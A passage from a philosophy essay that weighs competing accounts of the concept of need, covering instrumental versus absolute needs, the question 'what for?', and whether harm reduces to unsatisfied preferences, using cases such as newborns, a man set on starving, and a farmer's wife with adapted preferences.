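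Because Flew also counts what a person would want, his account and Frankfurt's agree about nearly every hospital patient. They disagree about a patient who understands his illness, thinks clearly and still does not want to get better. Flew has to say that this patient does not need medicine, while Frankfurt can say that he needs it but has decided to go without it.

### Knowingly preferring the harm

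In *Necessity and desire*, Frankfurt grants that it often makes good sense for a person to sacrifice something he needs, even very badly, for something he merely desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher James Griffin, in which a group of scholars must choose between exercise equipment for their health and a library extension. The equipment meets a need, while the extension would only satisfy an informed desire. The scholars value the extension more, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead.

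This does not conflict with the principle of precedence, which compares one person's need with another person's desire, whereas the scholars are giving up their own health for their own library. If a rich neighbour wanted the money for a library of his own, the scholars' need for exercise would still count against his desire.

The example does limit what follows from calling a need inescapable. Thomson is right that the scholars cannot avoid the choice between exercising and damaging their health, but that doesn't settle which they should choose. He warns that a person can know all the facts and still want what is bad for him, for instance because he is bored or in low spirits. That may be true of some people who neglect their health, but the scholars could be cheerful and have thought about the choice for months.

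Clear-headed people who prefer bad backs and a bigger library accept one harm for the sake of a greater good. They would presumably take the exercise equipment as well if it were free, and they would regret their bad backs even if they never regretted the library. A critic may conclude from their preference that bad backs are no harm to them, but then they would have sacrificed nothing by going without exercise.

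## Whether asking "what for?" shows that every need depends on an end

Barry, Flew and Frankfurt all start from the observation that whenever somebody needs a thing, we can ask what he needs it for. Wiggins and Thomson can accept this. They think the answer is sometimes part of the meaning of "need", which in its most important use already refers to avoiding harm. The disagreement is partly about whether "need" really has this special sense with a fixed end, and partly about whether a person would still need food if food served nobody's purposes. We might settle the first question, which is about language, without settling the second, which is about needs themselves.

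### Three accounts of one word

Fletcher compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination". Philosophers often use such pairs to introduce two kinds of need, but they disagree about how the sentences work.

On Wiggins's account, the sentences use "need" in two different senses. "Hillary needs water" is complete and means that she will come to harm without it. The other sentence uses the instrumental sense, which leaves the purpose open, so the speaker has to mention the nomination. McLeod reports an example from Wiggins in which we can agree that a man needs £200 to buy a suit and still say that he doesn't need £200.

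On Brandon's account, "need" has one sense, which always requires an end to complete it. The sentence about delegates states the end, but the sentence about water leaves it out, so hearers who know nothing of Hillary's plans assume it is survival or avoiding harm. If she is sitting in front of a box of watercolours, they will assume it is painting. Brandon takes our readiness to accept and deny the same claim of need as a sign of ellipsis. Two people who face each other can disagree about whether the door is "on the left" and both be right, but nobody concludes that "left" has two senses. Brandon also points out that we want some things for the sake of others and eventually reach things we just want, yet nobody thinks that "want" changes its meaning there.

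Fletcher borrows his account from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's work on "must". "Morally speaking, John must tell the truth" and "What goes up must come down" involve different kinds of necessity, but Kratzer gives "must" a single meaning in both. Roughly, a sentence with "must" says that something happens in every possible course of events that meets some standard. The standard is morality in the first sentence and the laws of nature in the second. Speakers can name the standard or leave it to be understood from context.

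Fletcher treats "need" in the same way. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win" is true if she has that many delegates in every possible course of events in which everyone follows the election rules and she wins. "Hillary needs water" doesn't specify a standard. If she is badly dehydrated, the standard is presumably her own good. But Fletcher also imagines a government that requires citizens to carry water at all times, in which case the standard could be the law. Or she might need the water for her prize plants.

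| | "Hillary needs water" | "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" |
|---|---|---|
| Two senses (Wiggins) | Absolute sense: she will be harmed without water | Instrumental sense, with the purpose stated |
| One elliptical sense (Brandon) | Hearers supply the end, by default her survival or avoiding harm | The speaker supplies the end |
| One modal meaning (Fletcher) | She has water in every possibility that meets some standard, which the context supplies | She has 2,383 delegates in every possibility in which she wins under the rules |

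All three accounts can make both sentences true, so the pair alone doesn't show which is right. Fletcher argues against giving "need" two senses by comparing it with "bank". A river bank and a bank that lends money have nothing relevant in common, whereas both Hillary sentences are about what is necessary. He also notes that "Hillary must have water but she doesn't need it" sounds contradictory unless the speaker has two standards in mind. An account with one meaning is simpler and makes it easier to explain how people learn the word and understand it in new situations. These reasons seem enough to make positing a second sense a last resort.

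Brandon and Fletcher disagree about sentences that seem to involve no end. Suppose a judge says that a burglar needs to be punished. Brandon has to find an end, such as deterring other burglars, but the judge may think only that the burglar deserves it. If we ask her "what for?", she will answer "for burglary", which is a reason to punish him but not something the punishment would achieve. Fletcher can say that the standard is moral, without having to find an end.

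Fletcher's account also implies, oddly, that Hillary needs two and two to make four, because two and two make four in every possibility in which she avoids harm. Fletcher accepts that such sentences are true and says they are merely weird to assert. Colton raised the same difficulty for Wiggins, and the consequence is no easier to accept here.

Morality also cannot be the standard behind the needs that matter most. Fletcher imagines an unconscious, severely dehydrated person whom nobody can help. Since nobody has a duty to provide water, morality does not require that this person have any, but the person plainly needs it. Fletcher concludes that defenders of needs should appeal to the person's own good, which he explains in terms of harm.

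### "Needs" and "has a need"

Shaw describes a difference between the verb "need" and the noun "need" that none of these accounts explains. A wicked king who has ordered Tom's execution can say "Tom needs to be executed", but it would be strange to say "Tom has a need to be executed". A by-law can make it true that the noise needs to stay below 80 decibels, but the noise doesn't have a need to be quiet.

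Shaw's explanation is that the sentences have different structures. We can rephrase "Tom seems to be sleeping" as "it seems that Tom is sleeping", but we can't do the same with "Tom wants to sleep", because someone has to want it. "The noise needs to stay below 80 decibels" behaves like the sentence with "seems". It means that something is necessary, without attributing a need to the noise. "Has a need" behaves like "wants" and always attributes the need to its subject. Colton makes a similar distinction about an employee who "needs firing", since the firing is not a need of his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Ferrari that needs new leather seats, and here too any need belongs to the owner, not the car.

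An earlier proposal in linguistics, which would have supported Flew's view, was that "has a need" refers to the subject's desires. Shaw objects that plants have a need for water and sunlight, although they desire nothing. Desire is not always enough either, since if Tom dislikes his nose and wants an operation, it still seems false that he has a need for plastic surgery. Saying that he has such a need starts to sound better if he has been obsessed with his nose for years, and a heroin addict in withdrawal can have a need for the drug. Shaw concludes that such sentences refer by default to the subject's welfare, but that a strong desire can take the place of welfare.

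If this is right, the sentences about Hillary differ more than Fletcher allows. "Hillary has a need for water" sounds natural, but "Hillary has a need for 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" sounds forced, as does an example in Shaw's paper about having "a need to catch the 9:15 train" to get to a meeting. Wiggins was therefore partly right. Saying that someone "has a need" tends to concern welfare because of how the sentence works, and "must" has no similar tendency.

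However, Wiggins claimed more than a tendency. Shaw leaves open whether "need" has two meanings or a single meaning that fits into two structures. In *Needs as Causes*, Shaw (2024) also shows that what a need is for can still depend on context. "Tom needs to drink water" may concern his survival if he is dangerously dehydrated, or his wish not to hiccup in a work meeting if he has just eaten something spicy. The need is Tom's own in both cases. Building a theory of needs on the English verb would also be unwise, because many languages, including French and Russian, have only the construction with the noun, as Shaw notes.

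### King Lear and the fixed end

In the second act of *King Lear*, Lear's daughters challenge his retinue of knights with a version of "what for?" Goneril asks why he needs twenty-five followers, or ten, or five, when her own servants can look after him, and Regan asks why he needs even one. Lear answers "O, reason not the need", from which Brandon took the title of his first paper on the subject. Lear adds that if nature gets only what it needs, "Man's life is cheap as beast's."

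Brandon's worry about officials who reduce needs to bare survival, as in the bus pass case, is also a worry about fixed ends. If "need" by itself refers to avoiding harm, people like Regan can deny needs simply by interpreting harm strictly enough. Wiggins also complained that bureaucrats construe "vital interests" so narrowly that they cover little more than the bare prerequisites of life. But Brandon thinks Wiggins did something similar when he held the motorway planners to the absolute sense of "need". Wiggins's end was less meagre than the bureaucrats', but he too chose one that would make his opponents' claim false. Brandon would rather look for an end that makes the claim true and interesting, then ask whether that end is worth the cost.

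His advice suits the planners better than it suits Lear. If asked to state his end, Lear might have said that the knights let him live as a man who was once a king, and Regan would have replied that this was not worth the cost of feeding them. If every end has to be defended on its merits, someone with little power may lose the argument about food as well as the one about knights. A fixed end at least stops officials from reopening the question of whether that person should eat. Brandon also admits that it is often almost impossible to say exactly what we need a thing for, and Lear himself starts to explain what "true need" is but breaks off to pray for patience.

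Wiggins could adopt Brandon's practice of stating ends without giving up absolute needs. Officials could also misuse Brandon's account, because its default end is survival or avoiding harm, and they can narrow that default as easily as they can narrow a definition of "need". The worry about misuse is a reason to be careful with unstated ends, but not to prefer one account of "need" to another.

### Four theses

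Even if "need" has only one meaning, Hillary's need for water may not depend on anything she or anyone else is trying to achieve. McLeod separates four theses that instrumentalists, who hold that all needs are instrumental, usually accept together. Slightly simplified, they are:

- **T1.** Whenever A needs X, there is something that A needs X for.
- **T2.** Every true statement of the form "A needs X" is elliptical for a statement of the form "A needs X in order to F".
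- **T3.** What fills the place of F is always an end, goal or purpose.
- **T4.** Every need exists only because of an end, goal or purpose, which may belong to the being that has the need or to another being in the same world.

T3 excludes what McLeod calls mere outcomes. If rain makes a seedling grow, the growth is an outcome of the rain but need not be anybody's purpose.

Wiggins can accept T1 and reject T2. A person can also accept T1 and T2 but reject T3, by arguing that seedlings need water for growth, which is only an outcome. On McLeod's reading, this was roughly Alan White's position. White thought that a person who needs a thing must need it for something, but he also believed in needs that do not depend on any mind.

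Even together, T1, T2 and T3 do not support T4, the thesis that the purpose always explains the need. If every need did serve a purpose, the need might still explain the purpose, as when a walker sets out to find a stream because she needs water.

Asking "what for?" gives direct evidence only for T1. Instrumentalists often go straight from T1 to their conclusion. McLeod quotes Per-Erik Liss, who wrote on health care need, as saying that "[t]he thing needed is always needed for something: need is instrumental". Absolutists can accept the first half, which is T1, but they deny the second, which is roughly T4.

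### Flew's two arguments

Flew says little in direct support of instrumentalism, but McLeod reconstructs two arguments from his remarks. The first goes as follows.

1. Whenever someone says that A needs X, it is appropriate to ask "what for?"
2. The proper answer has the form "A needs X in order to F".
3. Such an answer refers to some further function, purpose or end.
4. If A needs X for a function, purpose or end, then A's need is hypothetical and not absolute.
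5. So no true statement of the form "A needs X" concerns an absolute need.
6. If there were absolute needs, some true statements of this form would concern them.
7. So there are no absolute needs.

The argument is valid, but McLeod rejects step 4. A need is hypothetical in Flew's sense if it depends on what somebody wants, and functions do not depend on wants. People need oxygen to breathe whether or not they want to breathe. The statement "if you want to breathe, you must have oxygen" is true only because oxygen is necessary for breathing, and that necessity does not come from anyone's desire.

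Flew could reply that something can be necessary for an outcome without being needed. Iron cannot rust without oxygen, whatever anybody wants, but iron does not need oxygen. McLeod says that a comfortable environment is necessary for his writing even when he has no wish to write, and that at those times he does not need one for that purpose. Flew might likewise say that oxygen is always necessary for breathing, but that someone needs it only if he wants to breathe or would want to.

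The oxygen example does not rule out this reply. It shows that the necessity does not come from a desire, but the need still might. To refute step 4, McLeod must give an example of a being that clearly needs something but does not desire what it needs that thing for.

Flew's second argument is that if there were absolute needs, it would sometimes be inept to ask "what for?" It never is, so there are none. McLeod thinks the first premise is too strong. Suppose Smith hears that Brown needs food and asks what for. Brown might need it to survive or for a party. Even if "need" sometimes refers to avoiding harm, Smith has good reason to ask, because he cannot tell whether the speaker is using it that way. A question can also be sensible when only one answer is possible. A child who asks what a kettle is for learns something, although anyone who knows the word "kettle" knows the answer.

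McLeod traces both mistakes to the assumption that whatever is necessary *for* something serves a purpose. He compares "It is necessary for me to obtain a ticket to Liverpool" with "It is necessary for me to have physical parts." Only the ticket serves a plan. Having physical parts is not a morally interesting need, since nobody can exist even briefly without them, whereas people can go without food for some time. But "it is necessary for Brown to eat in order to survive" resembles the sentence about physical parts in that it doesn't refer to anyone's plan to keep Brown alive. It means only that Brown cannot survive without eating.

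### Plants and newborns

McLeod then presents instrumentalists with a dilemma. If by "ends, goals and purposes" they mean only the kind that a being with a mind can have, then plants and newborn babies have no needs of their own, and nothing would need anything in a world without minds. If they also mean biological functions, such as that of a root, then an absolutist can agree that every need is for an end.

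An instrumentalist who takes the first option can point out that T4 allows the purpose to belong to somebody else. On this view, a tomato plant needs water because the gardener wants tomatoes, and a baby needs milk because its parents want it to live. This works for some needs that people attribute to plants. A hedge may need trimming by Saturday only because there is to be a wedding in the garden. But gardeners have to find out what their plants need, which would be odd if those needs came from the gardeners' aims. Ferns needed water long before any animal could have a purpose, and a weed needs water even when the gardener wants it to die.

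Elizabeth Anscombe anticipated this reply in 1958. In a passage that McLeod quotes, she grants that whether an organism's needs have "the slightest influence on your actions" depends on whether you want it to flourish. But the organism has those needs whether or not you want it to flourish. The instrumentalist's reply is much worse in the case of babies, because it implies that a newborn would not need milk if nobody wanted it to live.

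McLeod argues that a newborn called Tom does not get his needs from his parents' aims, even though he exists because of what they did. McLeod compares Tom's needs with his being human. His parents' actions explain why Tom exists, but they did not make him human instead of something else. In the same way, his parents brought a being with needs into the world, but they did not give him those needs.

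The instrumentalist might appeal instead to purposes the baby, Tom, will have later, such as playing football or becoming a doctor, which he can't achieve unless he eats now. Fletcher accepts that newborns need nourishment partly so that they can develop the capacity for aims. But McLeod distinguishes a means to an end from a precondition for having ends at all. An author may buy a computer as a means to writing her book, whereas her education was a precondition for writing it and not normally a means. Tom's milk is likewise a precondition for his having any ends, and it does not become a means to them once he has them.

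Suppose a baby is born with an incurable condition and will live for only a week. She will never have any aims, but she still needs milk and warmth. A nurse who denied this because the baby had no future purposes would have misunderstood what a need is.

A bolder instrumentalist could deny that plants have needs at all, and say that a plant "needs" water only as a fire "needs" oxygen. But English speakers seem to treat the two differently. They readily say that a plant has a need for water, though Shaw's example of the noise shows that they resist attributing needs to inanimate things. This is modest evidence, since usage can mislead. The reply also doesn't work for newborns, because hardly anyone thinks that a baby's need for milk is a figure of speech.

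The remaining option is to count biological functions as ends. The philosopher Peter Hacker, whom McLeod cites, says that a plant's organs have purposes although the plant itself does not. A root's purpose, for example, is to take up water, because that is what it contributes to the plant's normal life. If "end" covers such functions, the absolutist can accept T1, T2 and T3.

McLeod thinks T4 still fails. We explain why roots take up water by saying that the plant needs it, so the root's function cannot be what makes the plant need water. This argument is convincing about roots but less so about the whole plant. Somebody could say that a fern needs water because ferns, like all living things, are organised to stay alive and reproduce. The end would then belong to the whole organism and would explain its needs.

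McLeod answers that an organism and the basic needs of its species always exist together, so neither depends on the other. On this view, a plant's own end could not come before those needs without coming before the plant itself, which is impossible. But it does not seem to follow from two things always existing together that neither depends on the other. A ball and its surface always exist together, yet the surface depends on the ball and not vice versa.

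So an instrumentalist who counts the functioning of a whole organism as an end may be able to keep T4, but the view then no longer conflicts with most of what defenders of absolute needs claim. The man with type 1 diabetes would need insulin because of how human bodies sustain themselves, whatever he or anyone else had chosen. Flew could not have accepted this, because he wanted each person's needs to depend on that person's own wants.

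### The man who is set on starving

Liss instead accepted that a man who refuses food in order to starve himself to death does not need food. In Liss's view, a need requires a goal, and food serves none of this man's goals. T4 would allow Liss to appeal to other people's goals, but that would make things worse. If the man's sister wanted him to live, he would need food because of her goal, and he would stop needing it if she gave up hope.

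McLeod opposes such views with the example of a hunger striker, whose protest makes sense partly because he knows that he needs food. A prisoner who gave up something he didn't need, such as chewing gum, would put little pressure on a government. But Liss has a good answer. Most hunger strikers would like to live and would eat if the government gave way. Food still serves one of their goals, though they have given another goal priority, so they need food by Liss's test.

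A man who wants only to die is a better test of the view. Liss could say that this man needs to avoid food, because eating would defeat his only aim. That is true relative to the aim, but the man could still need food, because needs can conflict. A driver with a stomach ulcer may need coffee to stay awake and need to avoid coffee to protect his stomach.

Suppose the man fasts for twenty days and then decides he wants to live after all. His body is in almost exactly the same condition a minute before the decision and a minute after it. Liss has to say that for twenty days he lacked nothing he needed, and that he came to need food desperately when he changed his mind. It is far more natural to say that he had gone without food he needed for almost three weeks and is now willing to eat. A doctor who examined him on the nineteenth day could have estimated, without asking about his plans, how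 soon he needed to eat.

We also use needs to explain what happens to people. Shaw quotes an aid organisation's statement that people were dying because they needed dialysis and could not get it. If the man keeps to his original plan and dies, his unmet need for food would seem to explain his death in the same way. Liss cannot accept that explanation, but he can say instead that food was necessary for the man's survival and that the man did not eat.

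The substitute works, which shows that Liss and an absolutist disagree little about the facts. Both believe that the man will die without food and that his wishes cannot change this. Liss only withholds the word "need" until the man has a goal that food would serve. A competent patient's right to refuse treatment protects him from force-feeding at least as well as Liss's usage seems to, and it lets his nurses say truthfully that he needs to eat.

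### What the answer settles

Asking "what for?" is often the quickest way to find out what a speaker means. Smith learned by asking it whether Brown was starving or giving a party. The question can also reveal that the end belongs to someone other than the person said to have the need, as when a minister says that citizens need to work longer hours. And some claims lose all their appeal once we know the end, even if they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that terrorists need access to bomb-making equipment.

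But even if "what for?" always has an answer, that may tell us little about what needs depend on. When somebody calls a substance poisonous, we can always ask "to what?" Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but harmless to most people in ordinary amounts. Being poisonous is therefore relative to a kind of creature, but it doesn't depend on that creature's purposes. Needs can be relative to ends in the same way. Insulin is necessary for the diabetic man's survival, and would be even if he had never thought about surviving.

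An instrumentalist can give up T4 and still hold the derivative-force claim. *Instrumental Needs* defends an account on which a need's significance depends on the end it serves, and sets out to explain how an end's significance passes to the need, and how much of it does. It also applies this account to "basic needs", though it notes that some philosophers think these require a different explanation. The examples of ferns and newborns don't refute this view. A fern can need water whatever anyone's purposes are, and its need can still give us no reason to water it unless doing so will achieve something worthwhile.

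McLeod and colleagues also reject this view of significance. They think that when A has an absolute need for X to do Y, the need ultimately gets its weight from the moral significance of A, not of Y. On their view, a baby's need for milk matters because the baby does, and a fern's need may matter very little. We can't decide between the two views by asking what the baby needs milk for, since both sides would answer "to stay alive". They disagree about whether her staying alive matters because she does, or the other way round.

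## Whether harm, and so need, comes down to frustrated preferences

A baby's need for milk can be independent of everyone's purposes and still depend indirectly on preferences. Suppose she needs milk because she will come to harm without it, and that harm consists in not getting what one wants or would want. Then facts about her needs are facts about her preferences. Wiggins's and Colton's definitions of need both allow this.

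The argument runs as follows:

1. To need X is to require X in order to avoid harm.
2. Harm is a loss of well-being.
3. Well-being is the satisfaction of preferences.
4. So to need X is to require X in order to avoid a loss of preference satisfaction.

The conclusion is weaker than the strong-want claim, because a person can require something to get what he prefers without preferring the thing itself, as the diabetic man required insulin before his diagnosis. A critic therefore can't refute this argument by pointing out that people often don't want what they need, and has to reject one of the premises.

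### Fletcher's case for reducing need to harm

Fletcher defends the view that needs are requirements for avoiding harm, and uses it against philosophers who want to rebuild ethics around need. The needs theorists he calls moderate hold that one kind of need is especially important because it is connected with a particular state, such as survival or the avoidance of harm. Those he calls ambitious add that these needs are morally fundamental and that the concept of need cannot be analysed in other terms. Fletcher thinks the moderate position is largely right and the ambitious one false.

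Fletcher holds that the standard behind the needs that matter most is the person's own good, not morality. If "she needs water" meant that morality requires her to have water, her need could not be the reason morality requires it. He then has to say how badly off someone must be without a thing to count as needing it.

One answer is a fixed minimum, such as the level of well-being a person must have to go on making choices. Fletcher objects with the case of Flourishing Felipe, who is living a very good life when he falls ill. Without a transplant he would survive and still be able to run his own life, but he would enjoy it much less, have moderate pain for long periods and be less able to pursue his projects. Felipe's claim "I need a transplant" seems true, even though he would stay above the minimum without one.

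Another answer is that people need whatever prevents serious harm, a fall of at least a certain size from their present level. This could cover Felipe, but it would exclude someone whose fall was slightly smaller, and it requires an explanation of how large a fall must be to count as serious. Fletcher finds it more plausible that a person needs whatever she must have to avoid harm of any size. This explains why someone with a headache can truly say she needs a painkiller.

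The case of Felipe is a good objection to a low minimum, but a weaker one to Colton's threshold of a life that is going well, since long periods of pain might well take Felipe below it. Fletcher's proposal also makes needs very easy to acquire. Suppose a billionaire would enjoy her summers slightly less with one yacht than with two. If a slight loss of enjoyment is a harm, she needs to keep the second yacht. Fletcher could accept this and call the need trivial, but then the size of the harm explains why insulin matters more than the yacht, and calling both of them needs adds little.

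That result may suit Fletcher, since he concludes that "[w]e don't need needs-talk". Whatever we say about a woman's need for water, we can also say by talking about what she requires to avoid harm. Fletcher also suspects that the word "need" makes it easier for people to confuse issues they should keep apart. He does worry that his proposal may remove the distinction between needing water for one's own good and needing a thing for some goal, because both become cases of requiring something for a result.

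Fletcher reduces need to harm and explains harm in terms of well-being, but he does not say what well-being is. His argument therefore does not reduce needs to preferences, since a person could accept all of it and still believe that well-being has nothing to do with what anyone wants.

### Brock and Reader on irreducible needs

Gillian Brock and Soran Reader are the main ambitious theorists Fletcher has in mind. In *Needs-Centred Ethical Theory* (2002), they argue that the dominant moral theories cannot capture the moral significance of needs. In *Needs, Moral Demands and Moral Theory* (2004), they add that reducing need to value, duty, virtue or care is unsatisfactory. They suggest that if existing theories can't make room for needs, a theory based entirely on needs may have to replace them.

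Their evidence comes largely from simple cases. If a passer-by gives water to a stranger who has collapsed from thirst, "because she needed it" is a complete justification, and asking for another would be odd. Reader (2007), in *Needs and Moral Necessity*, develops the idea by looking at ethics from the position of the person who needs help. She thinks philosophers usually look at it as bystanders and assume that a thing has no moral importance until it is shown to have some special property such as rationality or sentience. In her view, we must help people in need "because they really need us to", and this "must" comes from them, not from our feelings, will or values.

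The passer-by could equally well have said "because she would have died", which would also have been a complete justification. The simple cases therefore show that mentioning a need can be enough to justify helping, but not that need has a kind of force that harm lacks.

Brock and Reader's own definition also makes it hard to call need irreducible. They say that in the needs that matter most, "the needing being simply cannot go on unless its need is met", which explains need by what a being requires to continue existing. This seems to leave out Felipe, who can go on without his transplant. Brock and Reader might answer that he could not go on as the Felipe we know, since they speak of the existence of the being "as we know it". But they would then have to say which changes end the existence of a person as we know him. If years of pain and abandoned projects are enough, their condition for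 need looks much like serious harm.

Fletcher therefore seems right about the concept. But part of Reader's view is compatible with the reduction, because one can say that the stranger's death would be a harm and still hold that harm to her matters because she matters.

### Whether harm is a loss of well-being

A loss is normally a fall from an earlier level, and Fletcher measures it from the person's current well-being. This gives the wrong answer for people who are already badly off. A woman who has been malnourished all her life will not fall below her current level if she keeps eating badly, so by this measure she does not need better food.

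The obvious fix is to compare her life with and without the thing, as Colton does. But McLeod and colleagues report a standard objection that such comparisons make every failure to benefit someone a harm. The diabetic man would then need his new phone. Colton's threshold avoids this, but it also makes harm more than a loss of well-being.

Death raises a separate problem. Fletcher notes that if the dead have no level of well-being, someone who dies has not fallen below any level. Yet the diabetic man's death without insulin seems to be the sort of harm that explains why he needs it. One could say that death deprives him of the good life he would otherwise have had, but this again compares what happens with what would have happened.

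McLeod and colleagues (2025) explain harm by need. On their view, an agent harms a creature by damaging it in a way that reduces its power to meet its needs, or by causing conditions around it that interfere with that power. A broken tooth harms a jaguar because it makes it harder for the jaguar to feed itself, while a purely cosmetic injury is damage but not harm. To tell whether damage harms a jaguar, we therefore have to know what jaguars need. The account also applies to organisms without preferences, such as trees, whereas someone who explains harm by preferences must say that a tree cannot be harmed or is harmed in a different sense.

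If McLeod and colleagues are right, the argument from harm to preference fails at its first step. A defender could answer that the broken tooth harms the jaguar because its life will go worse. That seems true as well, and we cannot tell from this example alone which explanation is more basic. McLeod and colleagues concede that a full defence of their view would have to answer Fletcher's arguments, and they do not try to do so.

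McLeod and colleagues' account has an advantage over the preference view in cases of offence. Suppose a man strongly wants his neighbours to stop practising their religion. If harm were simply the frustration of preferences, their prayers would harm him, and he would need them to stop. On McLeod and colleagues' account, merely offending someone does not harm him, since he can meet his needs as well as before. Most defenders of the preference view will also want to deny that the prayers harm the man, so they will have to say which preferences count.

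### Which preferences, if any

The simplest version of the premise about well-being counts the preferences people actually have. *Desire-Fulfilment theory* (Heathwood 2015) describes the theory as holding that getting what we want is what is good in itself for us. In its standard forms, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person never finds out or feels nothing. The neighbours' prayers would therefore count against the offended man's well-being even if he believed they had stopped years ago. Other versions are about whole lives, and on these the best life for a person is the one he most wants to lead. The results can differ, because someone may prefer a life of difficult projects in which more of his desires go unmet.

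An account of need based on actual preferences works fairly well when people don't know how to get what they want, as the case of the undiagnosed diabetic shows. It works less well when someone has the wrong aim or has never formed the relevant one. A newborn may want to be warm and fed, but she has no desire to learn to speak, and she still needs people to talk to her.

Peter Railton gave a well-known theory of informed preferences in *Moral Realism* (1986). We imagine a version of the person who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and who reasons perfectly. We then ask what this ideal adviser would want his ordinary self to want, if he were about to take that self's place. This could be quite different from what the adviser wants for himself. For instance, he has no use for more information, but he might well want his ordinary self to seek some.

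Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach and worsen the dehydration. The ideal Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, however unappealing he finds them. Railton concludes that clear fluids, not milk, are good for Lonnie. A theory of this kind can explain most ordinary needs, since few people who understood dehydration would want to remain dehydrated.

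If well-being is pleasure and freedom from pain, the premise about preferences is false as it stands. John needs a painkiller because his migraine hurts, whatever he prefers. Some philosophers reply that pain is bad only because we want it to stop, which would make harm depend on preferences after all. But it seems at least as natural to say that John wants the pain to stop because of how bad it feels. The pleasure-based theory has its own weakness. If the child who gets too little iodine grows up less intelligent but just as cheerful, the theory implies that the lack of iodine did no harm.

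Objective-list theories avoid that result by holding that things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. People seem to reason this way when they talk about needs. Shaw suggests that ordinary speakers rely on an unanalysed list of goods, such as food, shelter and physical and mental health, without taking sides between philosophical theories of well-being. People can therefore attribute a need without thinking about preferences, but the items on the list may still have something in common. A critic may say that they are simply the things nearly everyone would want if well informed.

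Some accounts of well-being include needs directly. McLeod and colleagues think the core of any creature's welfare is having and using the capacities to meet its needs, though they allow subjective elements as well for conscious creatures. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, argues that for some people a central part of well-being is satisfying "personal needs", which come from their own commitments. This reverses the argument, since well-being now depends on need. But commitments are closer to preferences than bodily requirements are. If running has become one of the diabetic man's deepest commitments, he may have a personal need to finish his marathon, and he would not have that need if he had never cared about running.

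### Three people

The theories agree about most needs, so the cases that help us decide between them are those where a person's wants are absent, reduced or opposed to what others think she needs.

A hiker has collapsed. She is short of water and unconscious, so she has no conscious wishes. Her actual preferences still imply, correctly, that she needs water if we count the wants she had before she collapsed, as we do for people who are asleep. She wanted to see her children again, and she can't do that without water. Her ideal adviser would also want her to have it. On the pleasure-based theory, she needs water only because of what she will experience after she wakes, since she feels nothing now.

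If she will never wake up, the answers change. Water will bring her no pleasure, and it serves few of her earlier wants. Even an objective list may contain nothing she can still enjoy or achieve, unless bodily health is on it. McLeod and colleagues can still say that she needs water, as any living organism does, but that doesn't settle whether anybody has a reason to give it to her. It is also less certain that she needs water than it was when she was going to wake up.

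Suppose a woman grew up in a village where women eat whatever the men leave. She is anaemic and always tired, but she has never felt any different and thinks all women are tired. She wants to finish her chores and see her sons fed, and she does both. Philosophers call preferences like hers adapted, because they have adjusted to what was available.

If only actual preferences count, she seems to need no more food than she gets, unless more would help her do the few things she wants to do. This is perhaps the worst result for any of the theories, because the deprivation itself has removed the evidence that anything is wrong. The pleasure-based theory does better if she would enjoy an energetic life more, as she probably would. But pleasures can adapt too, and if she is as content as a well-fed woman, the theory gives no ground for saying that she needs more food.

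Informed preferences look more promising. An ideal adviser to the farmer's wife would know what it is like not to be tired and how she came to expect so little, and so would probably want her to eat more. But knowledge does not guarantee this, because the adviser starts from her outlook, and she might understand everything about iron and still believe that a good wife eats last.

A defender could exclude preferences that result from deprivation. But many people come to want less without having been deprived. A man who at thirty gives up his hope of becoming a professional footballer has adjusted to what is available, and we don't take his new contentment as a sign that something has gone wrong. To exclude the farmer's wife's preferences but not his, we have to say that she went without something important, or, most naturally, something she needed. The theory would then rely on a judgement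 about her needs to decide which of her preferences count. A defender might instead exclude preferences that other people imposed, but hunger from repeated droughts could have lowered her expectations just as much.

An elderly man with kidney failure understands that dialysis would probably give him two more years. He is thinking clearly, and he prefers to die at home within weeks. Dialysis would not be best for him on either version of the preference theory, but it might be on the pleasure-based theory if he would enjoy the extra years more than he expects. He needs dialysis on an objective list that includes life and health, though the list may also include independence, which may matter more.

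Defenders of informed preferences can explain why it still sounds right to say that the man needs dialysis. Railton separates what is good for a person in some respect from what is good for him on balance. The man would gladly have working kidneys if they came without three hospital visits a week. So he has some interest in what dialysis would do for him, but a stronger one in staying at home. Like Griffin's scholars, who prefer a library to the exercise equipment they need, he gives up one good for another. If he wanted death for its own sake and his ideal adviser agreed, this explanation would fail, and the preference theory would imply that he does not need dialysis in any respect.

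| Theory of well-being | Unconscious hiker | Farmer's wife | Man who refuses dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Water, to get what she wanted before she collapsed | No more food than her present wants require | To stay at home |
| Informed preferences | Water | More food, unless her outlook survives full knowledge | To stay at home, with some interest in what dialysis would do |
| Pleasure | Water, if she will wake to an enjoyable life | More food, if she would enjoy life more | Dialysis, if he would enjoy the extra years |
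| Objective list | Water | More food | Dialysis, though other goods may outweigh it |

Like the man who starves himself, this patient has a right to refuse treatment whichever theory is true.

### Do we want water because we need it?

Suppose an improved theory of informed preferences gives the right answer in every case, so that people need something exactly when they would want it if fully informed. A defender of needs can say that informed people want water because they need it, while a defender of preferences can say that people need water because they would want it if informed. Both explanations fit every case, so we can't decide between them by agreeing on who needs what.

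Railton defends informed preferences but thinks that the facts about the person are more basic. He compares an ideal adviser to someone who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. If there are objective chances, the judgement matches the chance because the laws of physics determine it, and the uranium's behaviour does not depend on anyone's judgement. In the same way, clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and his ideal self would want him to have them because of those facts.

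A defender of preferences can accept this about the fluids, since they are only a means to feeling better. Lonnie's dehydration explains why they would make him feel better, but not why feeling better is good for him. Perhaps it is good for him only because he is the sort of creature that wants it. The facts Railton puts first include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so preferences could still explain his ends even if physiology explains the means.

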